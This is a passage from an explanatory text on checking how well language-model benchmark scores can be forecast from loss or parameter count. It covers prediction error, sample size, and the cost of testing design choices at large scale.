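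A forecast from loss should also beat one from size alone. To test this, a researcher uses the same small models to fit one curve from parameter count to score and another from loss to score, then compares their errors on the held-out model. Suppose the forecast from loss is 61%, the forecast from size is 57%, and the model scores 60% on 1,000 questions. The forecast from loss was closer, but the score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so one such result is weak evidence that loss improves the forecast.

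How much the large model's loss adds to a forecast depends on whether it is measured or predicted. Measured loss contains new information, but getting it requires training the model at least part of the way. According to Choshen and colleagues, a model's final loss can generally be estimated about a third of the way through training. Predicted loss is calculated from the model's size and amount of data, so it adds no information beyond those. It can still improve the forecast by giving it a better functional form, as it did in Bhagia and colleagues' two-step method.

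Holding out one model gives only one prediction error, which could be small by chance. Van Adrichem and colleagues got more errors from each model family by fitting a curve to the smallest few models and predicting all the larger ones. These errors aren't independent, because they come from the same curve, so it takes several families to learn how accurate a method usually is.

Testing a choice is harder than testing a forecast, because someone has to train both options at the large size. A single correct choice between two designs proves little, since guessing would be right half the time. Guessing would get all five of five independent choices right only about 3% of the time, but testing five choices means training ten large models, which few developers can afford. The 25 datasets of Magnusson and colleagues are therefore especially useful, even though their large models have only 1 billion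 parameters.
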